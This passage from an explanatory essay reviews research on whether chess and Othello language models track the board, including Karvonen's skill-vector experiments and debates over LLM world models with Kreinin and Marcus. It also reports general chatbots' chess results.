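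For Othello, the results, summarised in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), depended on the training games. A model trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games did not have these problems.

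Lin's team found their heuristics in a model trained on random games, so a network can apparently use many local rules and still treat identical boards alike. Chess-GPT, however, learned from human games, the kind of training data that gave worse results in that comparison. Karvonen attributed the poor probe results on human Othello games to having too few of them, and that explanation may also apply here.

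Human games also make the compression test harder to interpret. A model trained on them predicts what people will play, and the order of moves can reveal something about the players. A legal blunder might be fairly likely after one opening and very unlikely after another, even when both reach the same position. A model that tracks the board perfectly could then accept the blunder after the first opening and reject it after the second, and the test would count this as an error.

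Even the model trained on random games gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues added up this probability at each move and averaged it over 1,000 games. The total grows as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The model's most likely move is almost always legal, so the total comes mostly from small probabilities spread over illegal moves.

### Chess models in hostile and rare positions

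Balogh and Jelasity call a chess model sound if it never produces an illegal move after a legal sequence of moves. None of their 24 models was sound. They did not test Chess-GPT. The most similar model they tested, the Lichess model trained only on next-token prediction, has 86 million parameters and uses a notation that gives each move's starting and destination squares.

Their strongest opponent looks one move ahead and picks the legal move after which the model gives the most probability to some illegal reply. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 games in which each opponent drew at least one illegal move from the Lichess model. The games began either with an opening from the training data or with random legal moves.

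| Opponent | Opening from training data | 10 random moves per side | 20 per side | 30 per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks illegal replies | about 39 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
| Plays random legal moves | 10.7 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| Plays the model's own preferred moves | 28.7 | 20.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 |

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model has not captured the abstract rules of chess and seems sound only because it steers towards familiar positions. The first two rows support this conclusion. The last row fits it less well, because 10 or 20 random moves per side made the model slightly safer against an opponent that played its own preferred moves. They might answer that two players who prefer likely moves soon return the game to familiar positions.

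The figures count whole games, so a single illegal move makes even a long game a failure. The opponent also sees the model's probabilities before each move. This is a fair way to prove that a model does not implement the rules exactly, but it provides much less evidence about how the model produces its many legal moves.

The same opponent beat the model trained on 10 million random games 97.2% of the time, even from familiar openings. This is the opposite of what the Othello results would suggest. It may be partly because a model trained on random games spreads its probability over every legal move, so an illegal move can rank first with very little probability.

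Many of the 24 models also became extremely unreliable once games ran past 150 moves, the longest in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models lack an abstract representation of the board. Another explanation is that networks of the GPT-2 design learn separate weights for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the weights for places beyond the longest game. Those untrained weights would disrupt even a network with a perfect method for tracking the board.

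Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, come close to testing Karvonen's guess about a network that sees the board. They trained a 270-million-parameter model to choose Stockfish's best move in over 500 million positions. The model received each full position as text, so it never had to track the board. They removed every position with an impossible starting set of pieces, such as three white queens, from the training data and used such positions as tests later.

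All of the model's moves were legal in ordinary positions. The rate was 97.2% with extra pieces, 97.6% with two bishops on squares of the same colour, and 90.2% on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. The model also played whole games of Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, with 96% legal moves, though it played them badly. In 1,000 puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, it made four illegal moves. Each followed the piece's normal way of moving but was illegal because the piece was pinned, so moving it exposed its own king to attack.

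Mészáros and colleagues read these results as evidence that the model learned rules it can recombine, and memorised patterns can't easily explain rates above 90% on boards so unlike the training data. Still, an exact algorithm would have scored 100% throughout, so Karvonen's guess looks too optimistic, at least for chess. The failures also show that a model can make illegal moves even when given the correct board. That fits Balogh and Jelasity's finding that most of their Lichess model's illegal moves were also illegal on the board their probe read. In both cases the model seems to fail at applying the rules to the position, so these failures don't show how well the network tracked the position.

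## Poor play in unusual games, and the dispute over large language models

Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, then had Chess-GPT play on against Stockfish at its lowest setting. The 16-layer model's win rate fell to 16.7%, compared with 69.6% from the normal starting position. (Its win rate was 64% in his general test, which limited Stockfish's search by time rather than by the number of positions.) Someone who understands chess can still play from a strange position, so the drop seemed to support the sceptics' view that the model had learned only surface statistics, such as common sequences of moves.

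### Expecting weak play

Karvonen offers another explanation in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*. Training made Chess-GPT good at predicting moves, whether or not they win. People who open with senseless moves are probably weak players who will go on to make weak moves. A good model should therefore predict poor but legal moves after a random opening, and Chess-GPT plays the moves it predicts.

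This explanation requires the network to estimate how strong the players are, so Karvonen trained a linear probe to look for such an estimate. He first tried to predict White's exact Elo rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. The probe had an average error of 150 points, but a probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215, because most of the players had similar ratings. He then tried the easier task of predicting whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe classified 90.5% of players correctly, compared with 69.3% for the untrained network.

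When Karvonen ran this probe on 4,000 games with random openings, it labelled 99.4% of them low-skill. This result fits his explanation but isn't strong evidence on its own. The probe was trained on real games and could give only two answers, so it had to assign every game to one of the two groups, even a game that resembled neither. The probe also can't show that the model's skill estimate affects its moves.

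### The skill vector

To test that, Karvonen edited the estimate using a skill vector, the direction in Chess-GPT's activations that separates games by strong players from games by weak ones. One way to make this vector is to subtract the probe's 512 weights for "low skill" from its 512 weights for "high skill". For the other way, which needs no probe, Karvonen averaged the model's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak ones, again between turns 25 and 35, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one.

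If *x* is the list of activations after a layer and *v* is the skill vector, the edited activations are *x* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the edit. A negative α should make the model play worse. Averaging worked slightly better than using the probe's weights (a win rate of 43.2% versus 42.2% for the larger model after random openings). The win rates below are from averaging, each over 5,000 games.

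| Model and opening | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The last column is weak evidence, even though Karvonen checked that over 98% of the model's moves stayed legal, because many kinds of damage would make a model play worse. Improving a model's play by accident is much harder. The skill vector contains nothing about the position on the board, so it can't have supplied the ability to handle strange positions, which must already have been in the network. For the larger model, the vector also added 26.5 points after random openings but only 2.7 in normal games, as one would expect if random openings make the model predict weak play.

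Still, the larger model recovered only half of the points it lost after the random opening, 26.5 of 52.9. The smaller model recovered slightly less than half, 15.6 of 33.9. By the usual Elo formula, the random opening drops the larger model from about 140 Elo points above Stockfish to 280 below, and the vector brings it back to about 50 below.

Karvonen left the other half unexplained. He thought that the models might struggle in games very unlike their training data, or that a better edit might bring out more ability, but he couldn't tell which. There is some reason to suspect a real weakness. Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model made illegal moves more often after random openings, even against an opponent that moved at random. Their model is different from Karvonen's, but imitating weak players can't explain the increase, because Lichess doesn't accept illegal moves. A reader of Karvonen's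 first post suggested checking how accurately his probes read the board in games with random openings. The result would help show whether the weakness is real, but his paper doesn't report it.

The same reader wondered whether 20 random moves might push any match towards an even result, which could make 43.2% a better score than it looks. Karvonen tested this by playing Stockfish against itself at different settings, with 5,000 games for each result. Level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 with no random moves, 81.2% with 20 and 77.9% with 40, with a margin of error of about one point. The results for level 15 against level 9 were less consistent, at 65.5%, 72.8% and 67.5%. Karvonen wrote that he was unsure how to interpret this, and noted that the stronger side had always played White, which might be a bigger advantage in a random position.

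Twenty random moves didn't even out the result in either match. Evening out also couldn't have caused the original drop from 69.6% to 16.7%, because it would have pulled the figure towards 50%.

### Nonsense questions

Karvonen compares the random openings with an older argument about GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published an exchange in which GPT-3 was asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it gave a date in October 2017. Hofstadter called such models "cluelessly clueless", though Karvonen says Hofstadter no longer holds this view. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis showed that GPT-3 continues nonsense with more nonsense, and argued that it has no idea what it is talking about.

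Karvonen replies that GPT-3 was continuing each prompt as if it came from a random page on the internet. If such a page contains a question about how to "sporgle a morgle", an answer in the same spirit is more likely to follow than a complaint that the question makes no sense. He cites Nick Cammarata, who told GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real" and found that it could.

Cammarata's instruction is like the skill vector in one important respect. The instruction doesn't identify which questions are nonsense, and the vector doesn't specify where the pieces are. In both cases the network has to supply this information itself, so its earlier bad output was poor evidence of what it could do.

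The chess evidence is much stronger, however. Karvonen could measure the model's estimate of skill, change it and count the results over thousands of games, whereas the GPT-3 argument rests on a handful of examples. To be convincing, that argument would also need evidence that GPT-3 doesn't answer "yo be real" to questions that are odd but sensible. Since the vector recovers only half of the lost points, the chess result gives no reason to think that imitation explains all of GPT-3's nonsense.

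This kind of defence can also be too easy to make, because almost any failure could be explained as a good imitation of someone failing. It is credible only where a test could have produced evidence against it, as Karvonen's could have.

This defence also supports part of the critics' case. If Chess-GPT plays badly because bad moves are likely, it isn't trying to win, and a model that makes up a date for Egypt's crossing isn't trying to inform anyone. The defence may answer Bender and Gebru's point about surface statistics, but it doesn't refute their point about communicative intent.

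### Losing the board by move ten

By 2025, people were using Karvonen's results in arguments about chatbots. *LLMs aren't world models*, by the programmer Yossi Kreinin (writing as yosefk, 2025), describes him playing weak, unfamiliar moves against a newly released large language model (LLM). Around move 10, it tried to move a knight that wasn't there. When he repeated the experiment for the essay, the model lost track of the board by move 9. Kreinin concludes that LLMs have read a vast number of games without learning that legal play requires knowing where the pieces are. He sees no reason they would learn it, because it would help them predict moves or commentary "very marginally, if at all".

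Chess-GPT learned to track the board from prediction alone, which is direct evidence against the reason Kreinin gives. Most games are new by the tenth turn, so a model that doesn't track the pieces will waste probability on impossible moves. Kreinin's argument is stronger for a general model. Chess makes up a tiny part of its training text, so tracking the board would barely improve its overall predictions.

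Kreinin also writes that LLMs learned whatever they know about chess by accident, without any effort by developers. That is wrong for at least GPT-4, whose training data included a collection of games by players rated above 1800, as Karvonen noted in his first post. Karvonen's explanation for the random openings might also account for some of the poor play Kreinin saw, since weak moves from one player make weak replies more likely. But it doesn't account for the missing knight, because no legal game contains such a move.

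A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, said that the essay rested on a misconception and linked to Karvonen's post. The commenter concluded that LLMs play only moderately well for reasons other than lacking a world model of the board. That conclusion goes too far, because Karvonen's result doesn't show what a particular chatbot has learned from the chess in its training data.

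A reply to the comment missed this weakness. It disputed the 1800 Elo rating given for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in the introduction to Karvonen's post, and suggested testing such models on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces.

Kreinin gave a better answer in a separate exchange with a commenter called libraryofbabel, who objected that Kreinin had inferred a fundamental limitation from particular failures, and that this came close to the "stochastic parrots" critique. The commenter pointed to language models' gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad, where the questions are new. Kreinin agreed that language models learn some things about the world, but said that their training objective doesn't require them to. He saw no more useful description of the cases where they do than "happy accidents".

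Kreinin is right that next-token prediction doesn't guarantee a world model, but "accident" poorly describes what happens with board games. Researchers have recovered the board from many Othello and chess models, and Karvonen blamed the main failure on a lack of training games. This suggests a rough rule that networks learn the hidden state when the text depends heavily on it and there is plenty of such text. The rule is too vague to predict which parts of the world a chatbot has learned to represent, so Kreinin still has a point that nobody can count on such learning.

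Kreinin also predicted that LLMs would never handle large code bases autonomously. That looks doubtful now that coding agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but his test was stricter and required teams to routinely work without programmers.

In another Hacker News thread, from October 2025, manmal asked how anyone could know that Karvonen's network had built a model of the board and wasn't just relying on text about good moves. timschmidt quoted Karvonen's explanation of linear probes. manmal was impressed by the accuracy, but asked whether an LLM could also capture arbitrary states of the wider world, for example by acting as a compiler for the programming language Swift.

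timschmidt replied with a more limited claim, that language encodes a model of the world and that training on enough of it produces a representation of that model, with varying accuracy. Karvonen's experiments support this well for chess transcripts, but they are only weak evidence about ordinary language.

### Marcus on chess

In 2025, Marcus made a broader version of Kreinin's argument in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of entities. He argues that LLMs play openings well because openings appear so often in their training text, but start making illegal moves by the middle of the game because they never form such a representation of the board. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen can't jump over a knight, but a reader sent him a game in which it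 tried to do that. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, to make an illegal move after four moves.

Marcus writes that he has seen solid evidence of a full world model inside a generative system only for Othello. As far as he knew, nobody had found one anywhere else, including in more complicated games. Karvonen had published such a result for chess more than a year earlier. Marcus also says you cannot point to the place in an LLM that holds a particular set of facts. Karvonen did roughly that in Chess-GPT when he located and erased single pieces.

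This omission weakens Marcus's explanation of the failures. He blames the design of LLMs, which lack the explicit board that Stockfish has. Chess-GPT also lacks one, yet nearly all of its moves are legal. The design therefore doesn't prevent a network from tracking an ordinary game, and chatbots' failures must depend partly on their training or on how people use them. Marcus could reply that an internal board that becomes unreliable in unusual positions isn't stable enough to meet his definition, and Karvonen's experiments don't rule that out.

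Some of the illegal moves are better evidence than others that a model had lost track of the board. In one of Acher's games, o3 tried to capture with a pinned pawn. Mészáros and colleagues' model made the same kind of mistake even when given the full position, so o3 might have known where every piece was. Kreinin's example of a knight that wasn't there is much harder to explain if the model knew the position.

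### How general models play chess

A general model's chess results depend heavily on how people present the game to it. Carlini described the surprise when gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI designed to write English text, played at roughly the level of skilled human players. This was one of two findings that prompted Karvonen's project.

*OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarised tests by the blogger Dynomight in which most LLMs played chess terribly but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did not. Dynomight's theory was that a model that simply continues text naturally suggests good moves, but plays much worse when the game is turned into a chat conversation.

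A good prompt can undo some of this. According to *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT played about as well as a decent blindfolded club player when the prompt told it that it was a grandmaster and each later message included the full record of the game so far. Calling the model a grandmaster resembles adding the skill vector, because it makes strong moves more likely. Supplying the full record probably helps too, since it looks more like the game transcripts in the training data.

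So a chatbot that plays badly in conversation may still be able to track a board. Good play doesn't prove that it has an internal board like Chess-GPT's, because a model that reasons in writing could keep a written list of the pieces instead. Researchers would have to look inside a general model to find out whether it has one. Karvonen created a possible model to study by fine-tuning GPT-2, an older general-purpose model, on equal parts web text and chess games. It learned to play chess and could still write plausible prose. He suggested studying it in future work and reported no probe results for it.

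General models were still weak at chess in mid-2026. On a public ranking from July, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1149 Elo, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 1119, roughly the strength of a casual player. Even the best models made illegal moves, and some weaker ones may have forfeited up to 30–35% of their games that way. The larger Chess-GPT model forfeited an estimated one game in about thirteen. The comparison is loose because the opponents and conditions were different, and the ranking predates models released in the autumn.
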